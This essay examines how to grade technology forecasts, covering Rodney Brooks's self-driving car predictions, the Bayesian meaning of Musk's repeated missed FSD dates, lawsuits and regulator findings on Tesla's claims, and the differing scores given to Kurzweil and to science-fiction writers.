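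Brooks put the forecast in a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking it wrong. The category is for things that look like what he said would take much longer but aren't what the companies had promised. Waymo's cars still rely on customer-service agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. During the San Francisco power cut, requests from cars to confirm that it was safe to cross dark signals overwhelmed the remote staff. Brooks also describes standing in his street to stop a Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a lorry while the lorry's driver was unloading a pallet. The car eventually turned round, and he infers that a remote worker had directed it.

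His objection is partly economic. Driverless taxis were supposed to be cheap because nobody would have to pay a driver. If a company must pay people to watch, advise and rescue the cars, it loses some of that saving and may expand more slowly.

The record partly supports Brooks against critics who accuse him of changing the rules after losing. In *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), 21 months before Waymo opened to the public, he wrote that "truly driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". But Waymo's staff give advice while the car does the driving, and the SAE standard also distinguishes between advising and driving. His explicit objection to remote overseers and to staff who merely set a waypoint appears in the January 2021 review, after the launch.

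The critics' better point is that his rule sets no threshold for how much help a car can need and still count as driverless. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. If driverless cars did all of it and needed help once every thousand miles, there would still be billions of interventions, and Brooks could still say that the cars were not driverless. He also appears to have overestimated how often the cars need help. In January 2025 he cited reports of remote input every one to two miles. California's regulator later put remote input to stopped cars at once every 200 miles.

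Brooks can draw two defences from his 2018 text that don't depend on remote staff. First, passengers can't really choose their drop-off spot. Waymo picks it, and has dropped Brooks half a block from his house in the rain. Second, he said his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", whose owners were making money. In January 2026 he put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, but that doesn't establish whether it makes a profit.

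| What the service must do | Score for "not before 2032" |
|---|---|
| Run with no remote help at all | Stands, because no company does this |
| Run with nobody at the wheel, remote advice allowed | Wrong by about eight years, too pessimistic |
| Stop exactly where the passenger wants | Stands so far, by half a block |
| Make a profit | Unsettled until Waymo's accounts are public |

The second reading is the most reasonable. Brooks compared the service with Uber and Lyft, and a passenger can now use Waymo in much the same way. Half a block is a small difference, and he could hardly have said that the service had arrived eight years early in look and feel if profit were essential. Brooks has since accepted remote help for another forecast, about taxis in fifty cities. When he reviewed it in mid-2026, he said that he would count services like Waymo's because "the world has changed out from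 under me". He did not apply the same standard to the 2032 entry. If he had, that entry would be the biggest error in his record on cars.

A grader has to apply the same rule to Brooks and the executives, because using different rules can make either side look foolish. If remote advice disqualifies a service, none of the eighteen industry forecasts that had come due was right, and Brooks was right about 2032. If it doesn't, four or five of the eighteen were right, and Brooks was wrong by eight years.

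### How easy is it to be right about "not before"?

A "no earlier than" forecast can fail only by being too pessimistic. Brooks said that electric cars would not make up 30% of US sales before 2027. His pessimism offended some people at the time, and one critic later cited this forecast as a reason to distrust what he said about driverless cars. The share was 1.7% in 2020, so it needed to double about four times to reach 30%. It reached 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, but only because buyers were hurrying to claim a tax credit that was about to end. In mid-2026, Brooks expected the year's share to be about a third of the 30% in his forecast.

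The forecast is therefore correct as a claim about the earliest possible date. Brooks nevertheless calls himself "an extreme optimist" for having made it, which is reasonable because it was a poor guide to when electric cars would actually reach 30%. A car maker that had planned for 2027 would have built far too many electric cars.

At least half of the twenty events whose earliest dates have passed still haven't happened. The forecasts for those events show that Brooks wasn't too pessimistic, but they are little evidence of his ability to pick a year, because "not before 2040" would have been just as correct so far. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots* (2023) treated his space forecasts as accurate because their deadlines had passed. One of them was that nobody would send two paying customers around the Moon before 2020, and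 nobody had done so by 2023 either.

Brooks predicted that motorways would not have lanes reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and that garages where cars park themselves would not make money before 2023. He had assumed that companies would be working on both. By 2022 he realised that hardly anyone was, and he asked whether he deserved any credit for predicting that they would not succeed.

Brooks's forecasts would be easier to judge if he had given probabilities, because "no earlier than 2025" might mean that he was 60% sure or 95% sure. If he had given 95% to each of the twenty, his Brier score would be about 0.05 with one failure and 0.14 with three. At 60%, the scores would be about 0.17 and 0.19.

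Some of Brooks's dates were both cautious and close, which is much harder than being cautious alone. These forecasts are better evidence of skill than a dozen safe predictions about things nobody has built. He said that driverless taxis would not be in ten major cities before 2025, and Waymo passed ten in 2026. The next launch of people into orbit on a US rocket was officially scheduled for 2018. Brooks predicted 2019 to 2021, and SpaceX did it in 2020.

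Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in as many as 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In mid-2026, eighteen months before the deadline, he declared this correct. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. He also pointed out that Waymo had recently taken its cars off freeways after several safety incidents.

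Waymo has expanded faster than Brooks assumed, reaching 14 cities by early September 2026. To reach 50 by the end of 2027, it would need to add more than two a month, and it added about one a month in the first eight months of 2026. Tesla's eight cities could add a little to the total, though some overlap with Waymo's. Brooks will probably be right, but he should have waited for the deadline before judging his forecast, as he would expect an optimist to do, especially since one of the figures he relied on was out of date within weeks.

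### Language models and rockets

Brooks's best-known successful forecast in AI is his 2018 prediction that the "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was then the dominant method in the field. He also said that somebody was already working on its successor and had published papers. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, took over public discussion in 2023, and their key paper dates from June 2017. Brooks says that he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be language models.

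In January 2021 Brooks dismissed GPT-3, an earlier language model from the company that made ChatGPT. He compared it to a ouija board and said that its ramblings would keep it out of any serious product. A year later he listed the candidates for the next big thing, including transformers, the design on which language models depend. All the candidates came out of deep learning, and Brooks wrote that he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade" if they were all the field produced.

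That was all it produced, since large language models are deep learning on a huge scale. Brooks nonetheless scored the forecast as correct in January 2024. His score is partly defensible, because he told a reader in 2018 that deep learning would survive and that he expected a new "poster child" for AI, with its own bubble of hype. He was right about what would become fashionable, but the forecast was wrong as a prediction that researchers would move beyond deep learning, and it deserves the bad grade by the standard he set in 2022.

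Brooks's score doesn't reflect the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, because he made no forecast about it. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by January 2026, and he admits that he did not foresee anything like that growth. A list of forecasts made in response to other people's hype will tend to leave out technologies that grow quickly with little hype. His method had put both reusable rockets and electric cars on the "easy" side, but the rockets exceeded his expectations and the cars fell far short of them.

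Brooks added five more predictions in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (Brooks, 2025), to be judged on 1 January 2036. He expects useful quantum computers to simulate physical systems rather than do general calculation, and the dexterity of humanoid robots to remain "pathetic" beside human hands. He expects several rivals to today's neural networks but no clear winner, and thinks the companies deploying language models will compete over ways to control them. He also predicts that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will matter to the future of driverless cars in the United States.

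These predictions are harder to score than the 2018 list because Brooks hasn't defined "pathetic" or "matter" in a way that can be tested, or named a judge. The prediction about cars already looks doubtful. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never happened. Tesla's Cybercab was carrying passengers in Austin by that September. Brooks could argue that the cars aren't driverless because Tesla drives them remotely when they get stuck, but that wouldn't make "years away" correct.

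### Musk and Brooks on the first public driverless taxi

Musk spoke only about Tesla, so a direct comparison is inexact. The closest match to Brooks's "not before 2022" is Musk's promise of fully autonomous Teslas by the end of 2018. That promise replaced a slower timetable Musk had given in 2014, and its deadline was still a year away when Brooks published.

| What counts as the first service | When it arrived | Musk: by the end of 2018 | Brooks: not before 2022 |
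|---|---|---|---|
| Any company, remote advice allowed, suburbs included | October 2020 | Almost 2 years too early | 15 months too late |
| The same, but in a major city itself | 2023, on the date Brooks discusses for San Francisco | At least 4 years too early | Right |
| Any company, no remote help | Not yet | Almost 8 years too early so far | Right |
| Tesla, with no employee on board | January 2026 | 7 years too early | No forecast |

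By the first definition, the two men missed by similar amounts in opposite directions, and Brooks was somewhat closer. His error of 15 months is a minimum, because he gave only the earliest year he thought possible and may have expected the service well after that. The altered date of 2021 now in his tables would reduce that minimum to less than three months.

However, Chandler is a suburb, and Brooks had specified a major city. If that wording counts, he was right even with remote advice allowed, and Musk was wrong by four years or more. But Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic about the fuller service, which he did not expect until 2032. His error was slightly larger than that of Musk, who was seven years too optimistic about Tesla.

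## What does a run of misses on one technology tell us?

Musk has been saying for more than a decade that self-driving Teslas are a year or two away. According to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Has Been Promising Self-Driving Cars For 10 Years*, he said in 2015 that the remaining work would take "thousands of people for two years". In December 2017 he again said two years, in November 2018 he said 2019, and in 2021 he said 2022. Someone who has heard these predictions needs to know how far to discount the next one.

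The arithmetic is easier with a simplified forecaster, who has said "within a year" ten times about the same event and been wrong every time. One explanation is that he is reliable but unlucky. Suppose his claims come true 80% of the time, so each has a 20% chance of failing. The other explanation is that he makes the claim every year however the work is going, while the event has a hazard rate of 10%, meaning a 10% chance of happening in any year that begins without it. Each claim then has a 90% chance of failing.

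If the misses are independent, the chances of ten in a row are:

Reliable forecaster: 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million

Same claim regardless: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 3

Likelihood ratio: 0.9¹⁰ / 0.2¹⁰ = 4.5¹⁰ ≈ 3.4 million

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the record is under one explanation than under the other. A reader multiplies it by her odds from before she knew the record. If she had thought the forecaster was a hundred times more likely to be reliable than to make the claim regardless, she should now think he is about 34,000 times more likely to make the claim regardless. The 80% and 10% are illustrative, but other plausible numbers lead to the same conclusion. With a hazard rate of 30% instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio would still be about 276,000. The assumption that the misses are independent matters far more than the exact percentages.

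### Do ten misses count as ten?

Musk's misses were probably not independent. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California collected some of his statements in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025), an order in a lawsuit by Tesla buyers. In October 2016 he said that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for Level 5. In May 2017 he said that software was the only limit on a planned coast-to-coast demonstration drive. By 2024 he was telling investors that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers of customers who had bought FSD, and Hardware 3 was a later generation than the hardware he had praised in 2016. If he was wrong about the hardware, that one mistake could have made his forecasts for 2017, 2018 and 2019 fail.

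If the ten misses are worth only three independent ones, the likelihood ratio falls to 4.5³, or about 91 to one. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when people from the same household give similar answers. They count n related observations as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two. By this formula, ten misses count as three if ρ is about 0.26. Nobody can measure ρ for a single forecaster, so the figure of three is a judgement.

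The smaller ratio is safer because treating related misses as independent overstates the evidence, and the error multiplies with each miss. The table shows how the choice of ratio changes the chance that the next claim is true, for readers who began with different levels of trust.

| Starting odds that the forecaster is reliable | Ten independent misses | Ten misses counted as three |
|---|---|---|
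| Even | 10% | 11% |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 99 to 1 | 10% | 46% |

The first two readers reach almost the same conclusion with the smaller ratio. Only the admirer who began at 99 to 1 gets a very different answer. She may have been foolish to start there, but a sceptic who cites 3.4 million to one to her is relying on an assumption that is probably false.

The smaller ratio also makes it harder to distinguish a forecaster who makes the claim regardless from one who is right half the time. It separates them by only 1.8³, or about six to one, so a reader can reject "usually right" but not "sometimes right".

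We can be more charitable still and suppose that a reliable forecaster has a 20% chance of adopting a false belief about any given technology, and that this belief makes all his predictions about it wrong. Ten misses then have a probability of 0.2 for him and 0.35 for the forecaster who makes the claim regardless, a ratio of less than two to one. On these assumptions, the misses are weak evidence about his general judgement. But if he is reliable on other technologies, we can infer that he has a false belief about this one, and his next date will be as bad as the others unless he has given that belief up.

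Signs that a predictor has learned from his misses include an explanation of what he got wrong and a change in how he arrives at his dates. In a blog post grading the predictions of well-known futurists, Luu found that the poor predictors rarely studied their past errors seriously.

### How likely is the next claim to be true?

Both explanations above fix the forecaster's hit rate beforehand. A reader with no idea what it is could treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n misses and no hits, the chance that the next claim is true is then:

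∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

This result is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives 1/12, or about 8%, after ten independent misses and 1/5 after three. The second figure may look high for someone who has never been right. It is that high because a uniform prior generously gives a stranger's first claim a 50% chance, and three misses aren't enough to outweigh that. A reader who began as if she had already seen eight similar claims fail would start at 1/10 and fall to about 8% after three more misses and 5% after ten.

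If a forecaster would say "within a year" whether or not the event was about to happen, his prediction gives no reason to raise or lower an estimate based on the hazard rate, such as 10%. A reader should estimate the hazard rate from other evidence, such as how far the cars go without human help and where they carry passengers without a driver on board.

### Can a reader correct the dates?

A forecaster who always misses in the same direction can be more useful than one whose errors are scattered. Suppose forecaster D's events happened three, four and five years after his dates, while forecaster E's happened five years early, on time and five years late. Both have a mean squared error of 16.7. D's average error is four years, and adding four years to each of his dates reduces his mean squared error to 0.7. The same method can't improve E's dates, because E's average error is zero. However,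 nobody could have known D's average error before his events happened, and it may not hold for his next forecast.

Something like this works for the factories and car models that Tesla already knew how to make, because Musk's dates for those were mostly only a few months too early.

For autonomy, the natural correction is to multiply the lead time, because a forecast for three years ahead can slip by more than one for six months ahead. The table shows the actual wait divided by the wait Musk announced. A plus sign again means the event had not happened by early December 2026.

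| Forecast | Announced wait | Actual wait | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015: fully autonomous Teslas | 39 months | 124 months | 3.2 |
| April 2020: robotaxis in some markets | 20 months | 62 months | 3.1 |
| April 2019: a million robotaxis | 20 months | 92 months+ | 4.6+ |
| October 2016: coast-to-coast drive | 14 months | 122 months+ | 8.7+ |
| January 2021: FSD more reliable than a human | 11 months | 71 months+ | 6.5+ |
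| July 2020: basic functions of Level 5 | 5 months | 77 months+ | 15+ |

The first two multiples are both about three. Musk's latest forecast is that unsupervised FSD will work worldwide in 2027. Tripling that wait gives early 2030, which is better read as an early date than as a middle estimate. The first two multiples come from the two forecasts that Tesla has more or less fulfilled, and both rest on a generous view of what counts as delivery. The multiples for the other forecasts are already higher and still rising. Across all the forecasts, multiples tend to be largest where the announced wait was shortest, as one would expect if the announced wait had little to do with the real one.

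The correction fails when the target date recedes as fast as time passes. Let L be the announced wait in years, and s the number of years by which the target slips each calendar year. The remaining wait then shrinks by 1 − s years each calendar year, so the real wait will be L/(1 − s). If the target slips six months a year, the real wait is double the announced one, and a reader can correct for it. If it slips a full year every year, the formula divides by zero and gives no date. Musk announced a two-year wait in 2015 and again in December 2017, which fits that pattern.

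Well before that point, small changes in the rate of slippage greatly change the formula's result. Reuters reports that in late 2017 Tesla promised a new Roadster sports car for 2020, and that in 2024 Musk was aiming for 2025. The formula stretches the one year remaining to three and a half if the date slipped five years in seven, and to six if it slipped five years in six.

Some predicted dates move back even faster. In 2001 the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Luu points out that by 2016 Kurzweil's date was 2029. It had moved back 18 years in 15 years, and was now 13 years away instead of ten.

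### Reasons to believe the eleventh claim

A person who predicts an event every year will eventually be right if it ever happens. If the event has a 10% chance of happening each year, he has a 65% chance of a hit within ten years and an 88% chance within twenty. A hit still counts in his favour, because it is eight times as probable for a reliable forecaster as for an unreliable one (0.8 against 0.1). One hit would reduce odds of 91 to one against him to about 11 to one, and he would need three, on events just as hard, to bring the odds past even.

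Correct forecasts restore less credibility when they are easier to make. Ashok Elluswamy correctly forecast that the Cybercab would reach Dallas, but he made the forecast only a month ahead, when the service was already running in Austin, so it had much more than a 10% chance of coming true. It was also his forecast, not Musk's.

Supporters can also point out, correctly in Tesla's case, that the newest claim rests on better technology. Tesla's cars now carry passengers with no employee on board, which is a good reason to raise the hazard rate, perhaps from 10% to 40%. But that evidence comes from what the cars do, and it would be the same if Musk had said nothing. Supporters could also have made this argument in 2015, when Musk said he thought Tesla had "all the pieces", and in 2020, when he said no fundamental challenges remained, because the technology had improved before each of those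 statements too.

A third defence is that ambitious dates make people work harder. They may, though nobody can check how Tesla would have done with modest dates. Even if they do, a date that is useful inside the company can be a poor guide for anyone outside it. An engineer may benefit from a target she has a one-in-five chance of meeting, but a customer who pays for software in advance because of that target may wait years for it. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021) reports that Musk said in 2017 that Tesla would be able to make 5,000 cars a week, and that factory staff suggested to him that the goal was unreasonable.

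### What the misses leave open

A run of missed forecasts doesn't show that the technology won't arrive. Ten years without self-driving cars are some evidence that they are hard to build, but a wrong forecast in each of those years adds nothing to it. The technology may also come from a company the forecaster never mentioned, as it did when Waymo opened its service.

An optimist's missed forecast doesn't prove the sceptics right. If a technology fails to arrive by 2018, that failure is equally consistent with its arriving in 2019, in 2040 or never, so it can't favour one sceptic over another. Brooks was right to doubt the early dates but, on the most reasonable reading, was about eight years too pessimistic about taxis that let passengers choose where to go. Luu credits the economist Bryan Caplan with 100% accuracy, achieved mostly by making very conservative predictions and taking the other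 side of other people's bad ones. That record shows that Caplan can recognise overconfidence, but it is much weaker evidence that he knows when something will happen.

### Is a promise a forecast?

Musk has called himself pathologically optimistic and, in 2023, the "boy who cried FSD", Reuters reports. SouthGATV's *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?* quotes him as saying at Tesla's 2019 event on autonomous driving, "Sometimes I'm not on time", and then, "But I get it done". The second remark is a forecast with no date, so a cancelled project would refute it but a delay would not. Reuters later reported that Tesla had scrapped a car costing about $25,000 that Musk announced in 2020.

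A forecaster who knows that his dates are too early but doesn't correct them may believe each time that the new date is different, or he may be using the date for something other than prediction. His wording sometimes helps us tell which. In October 2016 Musk said that he felt "pretty good about this goal" of a coast-to-coast drive, which sounds like a target. In 2019 he said that a Tesla would drive its owner all the way to a destination that year without an intervention, and he added that he was "certain of that", which makes it a forecast because nobody can be certain of a target.

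The misses can't show whether he was sincere, because an honest optimist and a cynical salesman would both have missed ten times out of ten. A speaker's actions are better evidence. The buyers in Judge Lin's court presented evidence that Tesla had not applied for approval to deploy a car of Level 3 or above in California, which it would need before selling one there. That suggests the company did not expect to need the approval soon, though it could have been planning to start in other states.

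Someone deciding whether to buy doesn't need to know if Musk was sincere, because his dates are useful to her only as forecasts of when the car will drive itself. Jalopnik reports that Tesla's own lawyers have argued in court that the self-driving part of FSD was merely aspirational. A buyer who accepts that argument should give Musk's dates no more weight than she would give any other aspiration.

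### How courts and regulators have read Tesla's statements

American courts have mostly asked whether Musk believed what he said, or who heard it, and Tesla has done well on both questions. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by investors over his statements about self-driving. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), a law firm's newsletter that also covers the Tesla case, says the judge treated his timelines as forward-looking statements. US securities law protects these if meaningful warnings accompany them, or if investors can't show that the speaker knew they were false. The judge classed "absurdly safe" and "superhuman" as puffery, the legal term for boasts too vague for an investor to rely on. The claim that statistics supported the cars' safety was specific enough to test, but the investors had not adequately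 alleged that it was false.

The investors lost again on 2 December 2025, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). The judges held that at least four of the eight disputed timelines were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk didn't honestly believe them. They also held that later events could not establish that a statement was false when he made it. The decision does not set a precedent, and in January the court refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

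The ruling doesn't make Musk's dates any more reliable. The judges found only that the investors had failed to make a case that he was insincere. They also set aside the later events, which are what a track record consists of. According to the decision, Tesla had told California's regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". Someone who does that every year will make the same mistake every year if improvement keeps slowing down, which is another reason to count ten misses as fewer than ten independent ones.

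Buyers have had a little more success in court. Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $8,000 for driver-assistance packages in early 2017, including $3,000 for FSD. In May 2024 Judge Lin allowed him to sue over the claim that the cars had the necessary hardware and the promise of a coast-to-coast drive by the end of 2017. She rejected claims based on progress at an "unspecified time", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Stay ADvised* (2024) reports. A deadline makes a forecast possible to score, but here it also helped the buyer to sue, so a company's lawyers have good reason to prefer vague forecasts.

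In August 2025 Judge Lin let LoSavio represent thousands of other Californian buyers, but only for the hardware claim, which had been on Tesla's website for almost eight years. She was not persuaded that buyers in general had seen the coast-to-coast promise, and one of Musk's posts about it had drawn only about 300 engagements. On 16 October 2026 the appeals court threw out her order because the plaintiffs could not show that all the buyers had seen the hardware claim either. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the ruling did not decide whether the advertising was false. Tesla denies the allegations, and the case continues.

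Ben Gawiser, a Texas buyer who paid $10,000 for FSD in 2021, got his money back through a small claims court. He cited Musk's forecast from that January that the car would drive more reliably than a human within the year. According to Playtech.ro's *Proprietar de Tesla câștigă în instanță 9.300 de euro pentru promisiunile FSD*, he won because Tesla did not respond in time, so no judge weighed the company's defence.

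California's Department of Motor Vehicles took a harder line on the names Tesla gave its driving software. In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's finding that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law, according to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge wrote that Tesla was following a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). She proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing instead. In February 2026 the department decided that Tesla had done enough, according to ClickOrlando's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026).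 Tesla now adds "supervised" to the name of FSD. The finding against Tesla concerned what the cars could do when they were advertised, and did not address Musk's predictions of when they would be able to do more.

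## Why do two graders of the same record reach different scores?

Most of Musk's dates were specific enough for two graders to agree that he had missed them, but broader descriptions of the future are much harder to grade. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often credit him with 86% accuracy, a figure that comes from Kurzweil himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions in a chapter about 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" and three wrong. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with him, later repeated the 86% in an article and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions as support. Dan Luu graded that list and found four correct out of the 59 predictions he could rate, or 7%.

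The two men graded different predictions. Kurzweil graded one chapter about one year, while Luu graded the Wikipedia list, which runs from a voice-activated typewriter due in 1985 to convincing virtual reality due in 2019. Luu's result shows that Diamandis's evidence doesn't support the 86% figure, but it can't show how accurately Kurzweil graded his own chapter.

### One chapter, several grades

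Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, also graded Kurzweil's 2009 chapter. He picked ten of its 63 paragraphs at random and judged five of them true to some extent. Two of his readers marked the same ten. One gave Kurzweil four and thought that score was generous, and the other gave him one or two.

Armstrong then recruited volunteers and published the results as *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He split the chapter into 172 statements and gave them to nine people, each in a different random order. They rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle, making 531 ratings in total. Their instructions, printed in a second *Assessing Kurzweil* post, were to judge the statements as they applied to the United States, to allow Kurzweil until the end of 2011, and not to give him the benefit of the doubt when his wording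 was ambiguous. Volunteers on Youtopia, a site that awarded points for such work, separately made another 204 ratings.

Kurzweil had graded himself once before. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted only 108 predictions that time and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

| Grader of the 2009 chapter | What the grader counted | Right, at least roughly |
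|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong | 10 paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| First reader | The same 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Second reader | The same 10 | 1 or 2 of 10 |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements | 42% of ratings |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of those statements | 30% of ratings |

No outside grader's score came close to the one Kurzweil gave himself, and Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. The outside graders also disagreed with one another, even about the same ten paragraphs. Instructions may explain part of the difference between the two groups of volunteers. Armstrong told his own group to judge each statement independently of the others, but the Youtopia group did not get that rule. Some Youtopia volunteers may have marked a reasonable statement false because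 the statements around it were false.

Other futurists have given themselves similar marks. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a post by a blogger who had read Kurzweil's review, reports that 66% of the blogger's own forecasts from the 1990s were correct and another 22% essentially correct. Luu mentions a futurist who claimed five out of ten, while most commenters on a technology forum gave him zero or one. But Steve Yegge, a programmer whose 2004 predictions Luu had graded, thought readers had been too kind to him and gave himself a lower score than Luu did.

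### How the same prediction gets two grades

Kurzweil predicted that computers with high-resolution displays would range from the size of rings, pins and credit cards up to that of a thin book. He scored this as essentially correct, citing e-book readers, a computer worn on the wrist, and the iPod nano, which was not much larger than a credit card and was worn on clothing. Luu scored Wikipedia's version of the prediction as wrong. He accepted that people used book-sized computers, but he required the other sizes to exist too because the prediction said "and" rather than "or". The two men could therefore have agreed about which devices were on sale in 2009 and still scored the prediction differently.

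Kurzweil also predicted that people would commonly do routine business by talking to software with an animated personality. Armstrong marked this weakly true because of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, although it has no face. One reader doubted that Siri could be called ubiquitous when fewer than half of teenagers had a smartphone. Another thought Armstrong had underrated the prediction, since most large companies already answered the phone with voice-recognition software. The strictest reader marked it false because using Siri was not much like a video call with a person, and the local cinema's automated phone line had trouble recognizing even the name of the town. Siri first appeared in 2010, as a separate iPhone app, so Armstrong could count it only because he had allowed two extra years.

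Kurzweil and Luu also disagreed about telephones that translate speech. Kurzweil conceded that none were on sale in June 2009, but said that by December translation apps were among the most popular on several kinds of phone. Luu, grading a similar prediction with a slightly earlier date, wrote that the technology was "basically hopeless in 2010" and still made comical mistakes in 2022. They disagreed because Kurzweil was judging whether people could get the product and Luu was judging whether it let them hold a conversation.

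Some of Kurzweil's readings of his own predictions are hard to defend. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked this correct partly because one company sold jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. A good test, from Armstrong's instructions, is what a reader in 1999 would have taken the words to mean, and few would have taken "embedded" to mean carried in a pocket.

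A score can depend on whether the grader splits a passage into separate predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, but wondered whether the second deserved any credit. Kurzweil gets half marks if the grader counts two predictions and none if the grader counts one. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster. When three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, a grader who separates them records four misses instead of one.

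### Near misses

Kurzweil has a reasonable argument for giving some credit to predictions that come true late. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires convincing judges in conversation that it is human. Kurzweil wrote that if a computer passes in 2033, Kapor will win the money but Kurzweil's vision of the future will still have been "essentially correct", because critics like Kapor think this will take centuries, if it happens at all.

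That is a fair way to compare two people on one question, and it could be done by measuring each person's error in years. It doesn't justify including predictions that came true late in a percentage of correct ones, because a reader will take "86% correct" to mean that the events happened on time. The 12 predictions that Kurzweil called essentially correct had not come true when he graded them. He said they were likely to come true within a year or two, so he was using new forecasts to grade old ones. For example, he defended a prediction about the speed of supercomputers by citing a machine that IBM planned to switch on in 2012.

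### The 2019 predictions

For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), Armstrong asked a larger group of volunteers to rate 105 statements from the same book's chapter on 2019, in random order and on the same five-point scale. Thirty-four people sent in 3,078 ratings, and 24 rated every statement. About 24% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", compared with 42% for the 2009 chapter, and half were "false".

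All the raters agreed on only five statements, which they marked false. Most of these were about virtual reality, including a prediction that fully convincing touch at a distance would be widely available. The raters disagreed most about whether a student's lack of a computer was now "rarely an issue". They rated the prediction that a human underclass would still exist as the most accurate.

Even these published ratings led to an argument about the score. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used them in a review of futurists' records. Luu objected that Karnofsky had taken 12% to be the share of predictions that were true, when it was the share of all ratings that were "true". If a grader averages the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 predictions, or about 3%, are closer to "true" than to "weakly true".

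Luu is right that the 12% is not a share of predictions, but his alternative, which averages and rounds the ratings for each prediction, counts a prediction as "true" only if nearly all the raters did. If 29 of 34 raters had said "true" and five had said "false", the average would round to "weakly true". Averaging also makes Kurzweil's failures look milder, because only 30% of the predictions come out as "false", compared with half of the ratings. Only four of the 34 raters had skipped questions as they pleased, which was Luu's reason for calling the 12% meaningless, and Armstrong found that leaving those four out made no real difference. A typical rater thought that about one prediction in eight was simply true, but only about one in 35 got that rating from nearly all the raters.

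### Did the science-fiction writers do "fine"?

Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history. A common reply was that people who try to predict events decades ahead usually fail. To test this, he asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and because they were famous for their stories rather than for correct forecasts.

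Arb searched only the three men's non-fiction, covering about a third of it in 475 files of essays, books and interviews. Arb and its contractors scored hundreds of predictions in three categories: unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, and ambiguous or a near miss. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Karnofsky looked only at predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

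About half of Asimov's predictions were right, and Karnofsky thought many of them were far from obvious. Clarke was right about as often, but his correct predictions were less impressive. Heinlein got about 35% right, and some of those were very easy, such as the prediction that nobody would travel through time. Heinlein also predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold. This impressed Karnofsky until he found another passage in which Heinlein said that medicine would conquer colds, cancer and tooth decay. A forecaster who predicts both outcomes is sure to be right once, so a grader needs to see both predictions. Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' combined record looked "fine".

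Luu thought futurists did badly. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he wasn't choosing people by their results either. Among those with enough concrete predictions to score, the business writer Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for the part of his 1997 book that Luu read. Luu gave Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, no percentage because most of his statements were too vague.

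Luu and Arb disagree partly because they graded different people. Luu's futurists mostly predicted sweeping changes, and Kurzweil is the only person whose record both discussed. But Luu also objected to several of the methods behind Arb's scores.

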